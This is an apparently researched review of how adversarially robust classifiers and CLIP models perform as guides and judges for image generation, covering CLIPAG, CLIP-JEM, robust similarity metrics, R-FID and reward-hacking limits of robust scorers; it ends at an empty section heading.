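That is a serious flaw in an explanation but less of one in an image generator, where it doesn't matter which network produced the gorilla. It also suggests that adding a robust gradient may not preserve much of the standard classifier's finer knowledge. Augustin and colleagues' numerical comparisons don't test this, because they used a robust classifier for all the methods. In their survey of 20 people, participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of images, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two earlier methods, but judged only 34.7% realistic.

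### A related test in a newer kind of generator

In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) applied an adversarially trained classifier to flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries random noise to an image. Because the network is imperfect, its samples drift from where they should be. The researchers found the correct positions by running the process backwards from real images. They then trained the classifier to tell these backward samples from ordinary forward ones, and used its gradient to nudge forward samples onto the better path.

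On CIFAR10, the classifier lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.47. Without adversarial training, its gradients became unstable, and extra correction steps no longer helped reliably. This agrees with Kawar and colleagues' explanation of why robustness helps, although the classifier here separates two kinds of samples, not object classes such as goldfish or birds.

Bojan and colleagues also trained a score model, which directly learns the direction toward more probable images. It did slightly better, with an FID of 3.37, and each correction took half as many network evaluations. They used only the score model in their larger experiment on ImageNet. A robust classifier may therefore not be the best tool for making samples look more natural. However, a classifier or CLIP adds information about what the image should depict, which this score model lacks.

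## Does robust CLIP improve text-to-image generation?

A robust CLIP can steer an image towards any caption, whereas Kawar and colleagues' robust classifier could only steer it towards one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It makes clearly better pictures than standard CLIP when little besides the gradient of the score shapes the image. The advantage shrinks when augmentation or a generator also shapes the image, and there is hardly any evidence about today's text-to-image models. Most of the experiments come from Ganz and Elad, who first tested CLIPAG in systems that already used CLIP.

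### Swapping CLIPAG into existing systems

The most informative test used CLIPDraw, the program that moves coloured curves to raise a CLIP score. Ganz and Elad had ChatGPT write 100 artistic prompts in the style of CLIPDraw's own, then made drawings for them with standard CLIP and with CLIPAG. They tested both models with and without CLIPDraw's usual augmentation, which scores several randomly altered copies of the canvas.

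Two larger CLIP models, which were not used to generate the images, evaluated them. One has a convolutional image encoder (ConvNeXt) and the other a large transformer (ViT-H/14). Each model matched every image to the closest of the 100 prompts. Retrieval precision is the share of correct matches, and guessing would give 1%. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of images, gave each image an aesthetic score from 1 to 10.

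| Guide | Augmentation | Aesthetic score | Precision, ConvNeXt | Precision, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentation, the ViT-H/14 judge matched standard CLIP's images to their prompts no better than chance. It matched about a third of CLIPAG's images correctly, so CLIPAG's gradient clearly adds information about the prompt that a different model can detect. With augmentation, this judge scores the two guides almost the same, although the ConvNeXt judge still shows a difference.

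CLIPAG's gains in average CLIP score also shrink with augmentation, and more consistently. Without augmentation, CLIPAG raised the score (multiplied by 100) by 5.0 points as measured by ConvNeXt and 8.2 as measured by ViT-H/14. With augmentation, the gains were 0.6 and 0.4. ConvNeXt's jump from 31% to 52% therefore came from a small change in score, probably because many prompts are similar enough for a small change to alter which one ranks first. With 100 drawings, a jump of that size is unlikely to be luck, but a change from 70% to 72% could easily be.

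Augmentation and adversarial training seem to have similar effects, but augmentation helps more here. Standard CLIP with augmentation beats CLIPAG without it on every measure in the table. Augmentation is only a partial substitute, though, because CLIPAG improved the aesthetic score both with and without it. The aesthetic model gave CLIPAG's drawing the higher score for 78% of prompts without augmentation and 66% with it.

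Augmentation also makes the program optimise a drawing's average score over crops and shifts, which differs slightly from the CLIP score that people usually report. Croce and colleagues point out that averaging the features of many altered views does not give the encoder's embedding of the image itself.

The size of CLIPAG's gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, no people rated the drawings, so the 78% and 66% reflect only a model's preferences. Second, the comparison may mix the effect of adversarial training with that of the training data. CLIPAG started from public weights trained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion image-text pairs, and the ViT-H/14 judge was trained on the same collection. CLIPDraw as released uses OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data. If that was the baseline, the judge's scores may be slightly biased towards CLIPAG. This bias could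 affect the small gains with augmentation, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 32%.

The second system, VQGAN+CLIP, does have a generator, VQGAN, which is a network that turns a compact code into an image. The program adjusts the code to raise the CLIP score. Ganz and Elad ran it on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and scored the results with the ViT-H/14 judge. Replacing standard CLIP with CLIPAG raised the average score from 33.4 to 34.3. They argue that the test was biased against CLIPAG because a judge without adversarial training probably resembles standard CLIP more closely. That is reasonable, though the shared training data favors CLIPAG. Whichever bias is larger, a gain of 0.9 with no measure of spread is weak evidence.

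CLIPStyler restyles a photograph to fit a text, such as the name of a painting technique. The only evidence from this system is example pictures. The original version trains a small network for each photograph, partly to make up for CLIP's poor gradients. Without that network, standard CLIP failed completely, while CLIPAG produced recognisable styles. With it, both worked, and CLIPAG's results looked somewhat better. As in CLIPDraw, the robust model matters most when the other safeguards are removed.

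### Pictures without a generator

Ganz and Elad then removed the generator altogether and let CLIPAG's gradient change the pixels directly. Their procedure resembles the one Santurkar and colleagues used with a robust classifier, but it accepts any caption:

1. Shrink the photographs of Tiny-ImageNet to 16 × 16 pixels and fit a Gaussian mixture to them, with one Gaussian for each of the 200 classes.
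2. Draw several samples from each Gaussian. They look like coloured blobs.
3. Enlarge the samples to 224 × 224 and keep the one with the highest CLIP score for the caption.
4. Copy this image several times, and randomly crop and alter each copy.
5. Compute the average CLIPAG score of the copies, and move the pixels along its gradient.
6. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times.

The main shapes appear first, and the later steps mostly add detail. Starting from plain Gaussian noise also gave meaningful pictures, so the blobs help but are not essential. The method has no other loss term to keep the image smooth or natural.

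On the 100 captions from the VQGAN test, the score rose to 36.8, which is 2.5 points above VQGAN guided by CLIPAG. Removing the generator thus raised the score by more than making CLIP robust had done. A generator restricts the search to images it can produce, and with that restriction gone the optimiser is free to climb higher. The rise doesn't mean that the pictures got better, and a larger test on 30,000 MS-COCO captions suggests that they were not very realistic:

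| Method | Inception Score | FID | CLIP score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, no generator | 18.7 | 42.3 | 34.7 |
| CogView | 18.2 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| AttnGAN | 23.3 | 35.5 | 27.7 |

CogView is an early text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters, and AttnGAN is an older and much smaller one. CLIPAG, with about 150 million parameters, has the highest CLIP score of the three but the worst FID. Its 1.5-point lead over CogView means little unless the same CLIP model produced both scores. The FID gap is harder to dismiss, because even AttnGAN, whose images match their captions far less well according to CLIP, comes closer to the distribution of real photographs.

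Ganz and Elad attribute the weak FID to style. CLIPAG tends to make colourful, "cartoonish" pictures, particularly when the caption contains a word like "magical", while MS-COCO consists of ordinary photographs. They suggest that better-worded prompts could help, and there is some support for this: adding "a pencil drawing of" or "oil painting of" to a caption strongly changed the style. A cartoon of a street market also fits the caption "a street market", so optimising the score does not favour photographs.

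Style is probably not the whole explanation, however. In their next paper, Ganz and Elad retrained CLIPAG with a larger encoder and got an FID of 47.6 with augmentation and 82.0 without. It is hard to see why FID would depend so heavily on augmentation if the only cause were a cartoonish style.

Some of the pictures also contained writing. One, for a caption about a "vibrant fiesta", included an attempt at the word "fiesta", and others contained parts of "town" and "tower". Frans and colleagues had seen the same shortcut with standard CLIP, and adversarial training on small perturbations evidently does not remove it.

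### CLIP-JEM: training on the model's own bad pictures

CLIPAG is trained on photographs with small changes. Its training doesn't include the strange images that 1,000 steps of optimisation can produce, so it doesn't learn to give them low scores. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) generated such images during training and trained their model, CLIP-JEM, to reject them.

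The name comes from joint energy models. An energy model assigns each input a number E, and treats inputs with low energy as probable. CLIP-JEM uses the negative of the CLIP score as its energy:

E(x, t) = −cos(φ(x), ψ(t))

p(x, t) = e^{−E(x, t)} / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is close to Srinivas and Fleuret's idea that a classifier contains a hidden image model, except that CLIP-JEM explicitly trains that model. The probabilities should not be taken literally. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the best possible image would be at most e², or about 7.4 times, as probable as the worst. Nearly all possible grids of pixels are static, so a distribution that flat would consist almost entirely of static. The formula is more useful as a way of ranking images for a caption.

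Each training step has two parts. The first is the same adversarial training as in CLIPAG, but with a radius of 3, which is twice CLIPAG's if both use the ℓ2 norm.

The second part starts with an image of random noise for each caption. An optimiser changes its pixels for 50 steps to raise the current model's score, which gives a fake x̃. The model then has to find the real photograph for each caption among all the real and fake images in the batch. In simplified form, the loss for caption k is

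L_energy = −log( e^{cos(φ(x_k), ψ(t_k))} / Σ_j [e^{cos(φ(x_j), ψ(t_k))} + e^{cos(φ(x̃_j), ψ(t_k))}] )

Lowering this loss raises the score of the real photograph and lowers the scores of the fakes, including the one optimised for that caption. A training step on L_adversarial + 0.1·L_energy then updates the image encoder, while the text encoder stays frozen. The fakes in the next batch come from the updated model, so they reflect its new weaknesses.

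Earlier joint energy models needed hundreds of steps to generate a convincing fake image. To save time, their training stored thousands of old fakes and kept refining them, which works with ten classes but not when nearly every caption is new. Ganz and Elad needed only 50 steps because they used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each pixel. They trained for 20,000 steps on captioned web images from DataComp. Training the largest model took ten days on eight GPUs.

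Both parts of the loss seem to be necessary. A short test run compared pictures for 16 captions early in training. The energy loss alone gave nothing recognisable, the adversarial loss alone gave meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and the two together gave the best pictures.

### What CLIP-JEM can draw

CLIP-JEM generates an image by starting from random noise and following its own gradient for 50 steps, with no augmentation. Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 images for MS-COCO captions and compared them with those from the retrained CLIPAG. They scored the images with a standard ViT-B/32 CLIP.

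| Guide | Image encoder | Augmentation | FID | CLIP score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-L | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-L | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM | ConvNeXt-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| CLIP-JEM | ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |

The models in the first and third rows have the same architecture, training settings and captions, and neither uses augmentation, so the 55-point improvement in FID comes from the energy loss alone. Augmentation has a far smaller effect on CLIPAG. For realism, showing the model its own bad pictures appears to matter more than making it resist small changes, though both models were also trained with the adversarial loss.

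The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM has the highest CLIP score in the table, but its images are among the least realistic. It started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights, and the score was also computed with a ViT-B/32 CLIP, possibly the same one. As in GLIDE, a scoring model so closely related to the guiding model may give high scores to patterns that only this family of models responds to. The ViT's images also had a visible grid, because this encoder cuts the image into squares. ConvNeXt doesn't cut the image into such large squares, and a ConvNeXt version of similar size reached an FID of 34.8.

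The largest CLIP-JEM has an FID of 23.4, better than the first DALL-E (27.5), with 846 million parameters to DALL-E's 12 billion. It is well behind GLIDE (12.2) and GigaGAN (9.1), which are already old models. CLIP-JEM's results are remarkable for images generated with a scorer alone, but they aren't realistic enough to be a reason to choose it as a generator.

CLIP-JEM does better at giving objects the right properties. On T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that combine several objects, colours, shapes and relations, the largest CLIP-JEM averaged 0.400. Stable Diffusion 2 averaged 0.368, and the best method in the comparison, which modifies Stable Diffusion 2 to attend to every object in the prompt, averaged 0.414. CLIP-JEM's lead over Stable Diffusion 2 came mostly from texture (0.613 against 0.492) and shape (0.502 against 0.422). A question-answering model graded those categories, so the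 gains are more convincing than a higher CLIP score would be. On spatial relations such as "to the left of", CLIP-JEM scored only 0.084, against 0.134 for Stable Diffusion 2. Ganz and Elad attribute this to CLIP, which is known to be poor at spatial relations, and further training of the same encoder did not fix it.

The other reported limitation is low diversity. Images generated from the same caption look alike, since almost all the variation comes from the starting noise. This is a good reason to use such a model to guide a generator instead of using it to generate images on its own.

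### CLIP-JEM as a guide

Ganz and Elad tried this with diffusion models trained on ImageNet without any labels or captions. At each of 25 denoising steps, the diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂₀, and CLIP-JEM shifts the estimate towards the caption:

x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + s·∇cos(φ(x̂₀), ψ(t))

The shifted estimate then determines the next, slightly cleaner image. This is close to the training-free guidance that Shen and colleagues studied, except that the gradient stops at x̂₀ instead of passing back through the diffusion model. Guides that weren't trained on noisy images are more prone to adversarial gradients, so a robust guide should help more here than it did in Kawar and colleagues' experiment.

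It is unclear whether robust CLIP improves text-to-image generation. The published examples show guided and unguided images generated from the same starting noise, and the guided ones take on the content of the caption. There are no FIDs, CLIP scores or human ratings. The examples also don't include images guided by standard CLIP, so they show that CLIP-JEM can guide a diffusion model, but not that it does so better than standard CLIP.

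The comparisons with standard CLIP use CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP, and the results are again shown only as pictures. Without augmentation, CLIP-JEM gave recognisable results in both systems. Standard CLIP did not, even though it matched its own drawings to their prompts with high confidence. It failed even in VQGAN+CLIP, where the search is restricted to a generator's outputs, so that restriction evidently isn't enough for standard CLIP's gradient to produce recognisable images. CLIP-JEM without augmentation did about as well as standard CLIP with it, so a user could skip the augmented views and save most of the computation.

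### Modern generators

In their 2025 paper on robust CLIP, Croce and colleagues named the guidance of generative models as a question for future research. No published experiment appears to have used gradients from TeCoA, FARE or a later robust CLIP to guide a current diffusion or flow model. CLIP-JEM, which predates their paper, is still the closest work.

Some recent work comes close to guiding text-to-image generation with robust CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put robust CLIP text encoders into Stable Diffusion, but used them only to encode the prompt, not to steer the image with gradients. Bojan and colleagues corrected a flow model by steering its images with a robust classifier, but that classifier doesn't process text.

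People who still use CLIP's gradient rely on workarounds. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator that learns from one picture and uses CLIP to edit it. At each step, the method blends the new denoised estimate with the previous CLIP-edited one, which gets 90% of the weight, so that the denoiser doesn't undo CLIP's changes. It also reduces the strength of the guidance to zero as the noise disappears. This reduction may protect against adversarial patterns, because the last steps settle the fine detail in which such patterns would be most likely to survive, but the paper doesn't present it as protection.

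Other methods let CLIP influence the generator only indirectly. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025), a small network chooses the strength of classifier-free guidance for a flow-matching model with about a billion parameters. Rewarding this network for a high CLIP score raised the score from 0.295 to 0.306 but worsened FID from 18.0 to 28.4. A constant guidance strength of 7.5 gave the same CLIP score with an FID of 31.2, so the network may mostly have learned to use stronger guidance. It cannot add an adversarial pattern to the image, because it controls only a few guidance weights and the generator is frozen. A robust CLIP would probably reward strong guidance too, and might not prevent this loss of realism.

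The lack of experiments may be partly due to a belief that robust scorers are too hard to train. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) accepts that robust classifiers improve guidance, but calls an equally robust reward model "impractical for human preference alignment" because it would need a highly expressive model and a lot of labelled data. The paper instead smooths an existing reward model without retraining it.

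That objection seems too strong for scorers built on CLIP. FARE takes little compute and needs no labels, so one could apply its loss to PickScore's image encoder without collecting new human judgments. The targets would be PickScore's own embeddings of clean images. It is harder to predict how much of PickScore's agreement with people would survive, since FARE lowers standard CLIP's accuracy.

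## Are robust models better judges of finished images?

Judging a finished image requires only a scorer's output, whereas guidance also requires its gradient. Unexpectedly, robust CLIP agrees with people more often than standard CLIP does about which of two images looks more like a third, even when nobody has attacked the images. Croce and colleagues reported this in the same 2025 paper as their image reconstructions. There is much less evidence on whether robust CLIP is also better at judging how well an image matches a prompt.

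### From an encoder to a similarity metric

An image encoder φ becomes a similarity metric when it compares two images instead of an image and a text:

sim(x₁, x₂) = cos(φ(x₁), φ(x₂))

The corresponding distance is √(1 − sim). Two images with the same embedding are at distance zero, however much their pixels differ.

A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) dataset tests whether such a metric agrees with people. People see a reference image and two alternatives, and choose the alternative that is more like the reference. The metric picks the alternative with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. It picks the first whether the cosines are 0.82 and 0.79 or 0.42 and 0.39. Only the order matters, so encoders with different ranges of scores can be compared fairly. Random guessing would match people's choices about 50% of the time.

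Croce and colleagues used two such datasets. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in things such as pose, perspective, colour and number of objects. BAPPS contains 64-pixel-wide patches of real photographs with various distortions, and the task is to choose the distorted patch that is closer to the original. NIGHTS is more relevant to image generation, because generated images are mostly intact and differ in content.

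Robust accuracy is the metric's accuracy when APGD alters the reference image within a radius of 4/255 to make the metric choose the wrong alternative.

### The usual trade-off in reverse

They fine-tuned three encoders of similar size on ImageNet with FARE and with TeCoA, and added the larger ViT-L/14 models from Schlarmann and colleagues. None of these models was trained on human similarity judgments. The table leaves out ViT-B/16, whose results were similar to ViT-B/32's.

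| Encoder | Training | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Standard | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 29.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
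| ViT-L/14 | Standard | 81.7 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 0.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 87.2 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 14.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 89.1 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 21.5 |

Clean accuracy rises in every case. FARE removes about 40% of ViT-B/32's errors on NIGHTS, and TeCoA removes about the same share of ConvNeXt-B's. Under attack, the smaller encoders' accuracy rises from nearly 0 to between 72% and 82%. This robustness is probably real, since neither ten times as many attack steps nor an attack that doesn't use gradients lowered accuracy for the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B.

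The results under attack look much worse on BAPPS, at between 14% and 29%. Random guessing, which an attacker can't influence, would get 50%. These metrics score lower because an attacker can still push them to the wrong answer most of the time, so on this dataset the models are robust only in comparison with standard CLIP. The alternatives in BAPPS are often distorted copies of the same patch, and the differences between them may be small enough for a perturbation of 4/255 to outweigh them.

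Croce and colleagues also tested metrics built to measure similarity. DreamSim combines three encoders and trains on NIGHTS. LipSim limits how fast its output can change with its input, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small ℓ2 perturbations. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of an older metric, LPIPS.

| Metric | Trained on similarity judgments | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked |
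|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, three encoders | NIGHTS | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| LipSim, most robust version | NIGHTS | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B | None | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B | NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 |
| FARE, ConvNeXt-B | NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Standard CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | NIGHTS | 95.4 | 0.0 |

DreamSim is the most accurate on clean images but has practically no robustness. The robust CLIP models beat LipSim and R-LPIPS on both measures, although they lack the kind of guarantee LipSim provides.

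The last three rows complicate the finding, because standard CLIP is as accurate on clean images as the robust models after a little training on NIGHTS. Its embedding must therefore already contain the information the task needs. Robust fine-tuning seems to give that information more weight in the cosine similarity, and training on human judgments can do the same. The robust models keep some advantage on BAPPS, where they reach nearly 75% after the same training, compared with 71.2% for standard CLIP.

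### Why robustness might help

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean little to people and emphasises those tied to the picture's content. They also cite findings that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture than standard models do, and that people rely on shape too. The cosine similarity between two images is affected by every difference in their embeddings, including those no person would notice, so removing some of those should bring it closer to human judgment. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

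Familiarity with ImageNet from the extra training can explain only a little of the robust models' gain. Some of the images in NIGHTS come from ImageNet's classes and others don't, and FARE raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by 6.6 points on the ImageNet part and by 5.1 on the rest. The perturbations must be responsible for the gain, because FARE's encoder begins as a copy of its own target. Without perturbed images, its loss would start at exactly zero and it would learn nothing.

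It is less clear that the perturbations have to be adversarial. One could run FARE with random noise of the same size instead and see whether accuracy on NIGHTS still rises. One could also blur the images slightly before giving them to standard CLIP, since Nie and colleagues found that FARE's first layer partly blurs its input. If blurring produced most of the gain, the explanation would have more to do with fine detail than with meaning. To test the role of shape directly, one could collect human votes on triplets in which one alternative shares the reference's shape and the other shares its texture.

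The uneven gains on BAPPS also need explaining. TeCoA raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 55.3% to 64.9% on deblurred images and from 60.0% to 71.4% on colourised images, but only from 78.5% to 78.6% on traditional distortions.

The reversal doesn't extend to every comparison between images. On THINGS, a test of picking the odd one out of three images, standard CLIP scored 50.7%, FARE 51.2% and TeCoA 48.1%. In finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, standard CLIP had an average precision of 74.6%, compared with 64.1% for FARE and 58.8% for TeCoA. Recognising a particular building, like telling apart cars or flowers, probably depends on the fine detail that robust models lose.

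Content filters are another use of image similarity. Croce and colleagues built one that gives each image the label of its most similar labelled example, and measured its accuracy on unsafe images, with and without an attack of radius 8/255:

| Metric | Unsafe images, clean | Unsafe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 |
| TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 |

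FARE matches standard CLIP's clean accuracy on unsafe images and keeps most of it under attack. It is less robust on safe images, where the attack lowers its accuracy from 88.6% to 50.6%. TeCoA, the best of the robust models on NIGHTS, is clearly worse than FARE on clean images here, so a good NIGHTS score is not enough to choose a model for other judging tasks.

### Similarity to an image and agreement with a prompt

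None of these results involves text, so they cannot show whether a model's image embeddings still match its text embeddings. Applying the same rotation to all of CLIP's image embeddings, but not to its text embeddings, would preserve the angle between any two images and therefore every 2AFC answer. But it would change the angle between each image and its caption, which could make the CLIP score useless.

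TeCoA seems to show a milder version of this effect. Its ViT-L/14 version beats standard CLIP on NIGHTS by 7 points, but the TeCoA⁴ model in Wang and colleagues' retrieval test, apparently the same one, was almost 9 points worse at finding the image for a caption. FARE is the safer choice for scoring images against prompts because its loss keeps the embeddings near their original positions.

Ganz and Elad provide the most direct evidence about prompts. They tested CLIP-JEM, the model trained to reject its own bad pictures, as a replacement for the CLIP score. On TEdBench, a benchmark in which a system edits a photograph to fit a text, they scored three kinds of image against the text: edits by a strong system called Imagic, the unedited photographs, and pure noise. They then attacked the images within a radius of 2/255, lowering the scores of the Imagic edits and raising those of the others.

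| Images | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edits | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Without an attack, both models put the three groups in the right order. Under attack, standard CLIP scores the noise well above the edited photographs, while CLIP-JEM keeps the order. But CLIP-JEM's gap between edited and unedited photographs shrinks from 0.021 to 0.009, so a somewhat stronger attack might close it.

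Ganz and Elad also mixed increasing amounts of random noise into Imagic's edits. Standard CLIP scored the noisier versions higher than the clean ones until noise made up about 45% of the mixture. (The paper's formula and plot are inconsistent about the direction of the mixing weight, but this is the natural reading.) CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. This is an advantage for judging finished images, which can be visibly damaged even when nobody is trying to fool the model.

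Ganz and Elad attribute the result to the energy loss. But they didn't test a model with adversarial training alone, such as CLIPAG, so the experiment can't show how much robustness contributed. They also didn't compare the scores with human ratings. Telling a good edit from static is much easier than choosing between two decent images for the same prompt, and researchers mostly need a scorer for the harder task.

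### Can guidance fool FID?

FID depends on a standard classifier too, which is why Ho and Salimans worried that classifier guidance might improve it without improving the images. Their experiments show that a generator can get a good FID without following any classifier's gradient. On ImageNet at 128 × 128, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. With half as many steps, which makes the amount of computation about equal, classifier-free guidance reached 3.04. But classifier guidance may still improve FID without improving the images, since two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons.

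The refinement experiment in *BIGRoC* gives some evidence that adversarial patterns don't easily improve FID by fooling Inception. If they did, following a standard classifier's gradient should have improved the FID of the diffusion images, but the FID got worse. It did improve for images from a much weaker generator, so the question isn't settled.

Generated images can get misleadingly high scores even when no adversarial gradients were used to make them. In Ho and Salimans' experiments, strong classifier-free guidance raised the Inception Score to about 420. Real photographs scored 331.9 in Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, though those used larger images. Strong guidance produces very typical examples of each class, which raises this score. As guidance increased, FID worsened to about 21.5.

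Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* that these metrics are easy to fool deliberately. They shifted each pixel value in ImageNet's photographs by at most 1% of the brightness range, choosing the changes to move Inception's features as far as possible. The FID between the original and altered photographs was 7,929, although the two sets look the same. They also optimised noise images until their features matched those of real photographs. These images have no visible content, but their FID was 1.05, better than that of any generator discussed so far.

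Alfarra and colleagues then replaced Inception with an adversarially trained version, and called the result R-FID. For the more robust of their two networks, the same kind of attack on photographs gave an R-FID of only 4.5. Distances in two networks' feature spaces have different units, so the drop from 7,929 isn't a fair measure of the improvement. It is more informative to compare R-FIDs from the same network:

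| Change to ImageNet's photographs | R-FID |
|---|---|
| Attack, at most 1% per value | 4.5 |
| Attack, at most 2% per value | 92.1 |
| Attack, at most 3% per value | 264.6 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 198.3 |
| Strongest blur tested | 89.1 |

R-FID rises steadily with noise and blur, as it should. But an optimised change of 2% still raises it slightly more than the strongest blur does, and a 3% change raises it more than the heaviest noise does. The robust network makes FID much harder to manipulate, but the score still doesn't match what people see.

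R-FID also does not resolve one of Alfarra and colleagues' own complaints about FID. StyleGAN2, a face generator, has a truncation setting that pulls every face towards an average one, which reduces both visible flaws and variety. FID rated these cleaner faces far worse than the unrestricted ones (21.8 against 2.65), which the researchers counted as a fault. R-FID ranked them in the same order (119.9 against 113.8). The ranking may not be a fault, since FID is supposed to penalise a loss of variety. The researchers acknowledge that they changed only the network, not the statistical distance, and that no metric of this type measures visual quality directly.

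### Errors that robustness leaves in place

A scorer can be perfectly stable and still prefer the wrong image. One possible example is a bias against detail, described by Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*. A prompt mentions only a few things, while a good picture contains many more, and they argue that CLIP penalises the extra content. In their rough model, the CLIP score behaves like

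I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(v) is the information in the image, I(t) the information in the text, and I(v; t) the information they share. Suppose the text contains 10 units. A plain image with 16 units, 8 of them shared, scores 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer image with 36 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√360, or 0.47, although it expresses more of the prompt. A cosine isn't literally a ratio of this kind, so the formula illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

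To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts into detailed ones, and generated images from both with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The average scores changed as follows:

| Scorer | Simple prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP image-text matching | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
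| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

Every scorer that uses the prompt gave the detailed images a lower average score, while the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use it, gave them a higher one. But the drop was tiny for HPSv2 and PickScore, the two trained most directly on people's choices. Another test paired an image that a user had preferred in *Pick-a-Pic* with a new one made from a detailed prompt. PickScore scored the new image higher in 75.4% of pairs and HPSv2 in 71.6%, but CLIP in only 52.8%. The bias therefore seems real for plain CLIP and weak for the preference models built on it.

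Some of the lower scores may be correct. An expanded prompt can add things the user didn't ask for, and a measure of faithfulness should penalize that. The comparison also assumes the detailed images are better because of how they were made, and apparently nobody voted on those pairs. A survey with ten annotators and 300 prompts did support the broader argument. Annotators preferred images from a generator tuned with the researchers' new image-only score over the original generator's images 70.9% of the time.

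Adversarial training gives no reason to expect this bias to disappear. FARE in particular trains the encoder to reproduce standard CLIP's embedding of each clean image. If standard CLIP scores a richly detailed picture too low, a perfectly trained FARE model will therefore give it the same score.

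## Can a robust scorer still be gamed under strong optimisation?

A robust scorer can probably still be gamed. Robust CLIP is much harder than standard CLIP to fool with tiny changes to an image, but a generator that optimises for its score can make large changes. For example, it can raise the score with garish colours or written words, which the usual adversarial training does not target. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned an image generator on a robust CLIP's score and then checked the images with human raters or held-out scorers. The closest evidence comes from ordinary reward models for images and robust reward models for text.

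### Small gains over a long distance

Suppose that a scorer's output can rise by at most Δ when an image moves a distance r, wherever the image starts. An optimiser that moves the image a total distance D can then raise the score by up to about

(D / r) · Δ

A PGD attack has to stay within D = r, so it can gain at most Δ. Nothing fixes D for a generator.

Ganz and Elad's CLIP-JEM gave pure noise an average score of 0.091, and an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 raised it by only 0.005, to 0.096. Suppose an optimiser could repeat that gain 32 times, each time starting from the image it had just made. No pixel value would move by more than 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, but the score would rise to about 0.25. That is higher than the 0.202 that CLIP-JEM gave to Imagic's edits, which do show what their texts describe.

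This is only a rough guide, because the gains may shrink as the easy ones run out or grow as the image moves away from anything the training covered. A large rise in score isn't a failure in itself, since any useful scorer gives a good picture a much higher score than noise. Adversarial training spreads that rise over changes big enough for people to see, but it doesn't ensure that people would consider them improvements.

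Fine-tuning loosens the limits further because changing the generator's weights can change every image it makes. *GARDO* (2025) attributes reward hacking to images leaving the region where the reward model is reliable. Many fine-tuning methods penalise drift from the original generator, but the penalty measures changes in the probabilities of images rather than in their pixels, so it doesn't keep images within the pixel distance that a robust scorer's training covered.

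### What the attack tests cover

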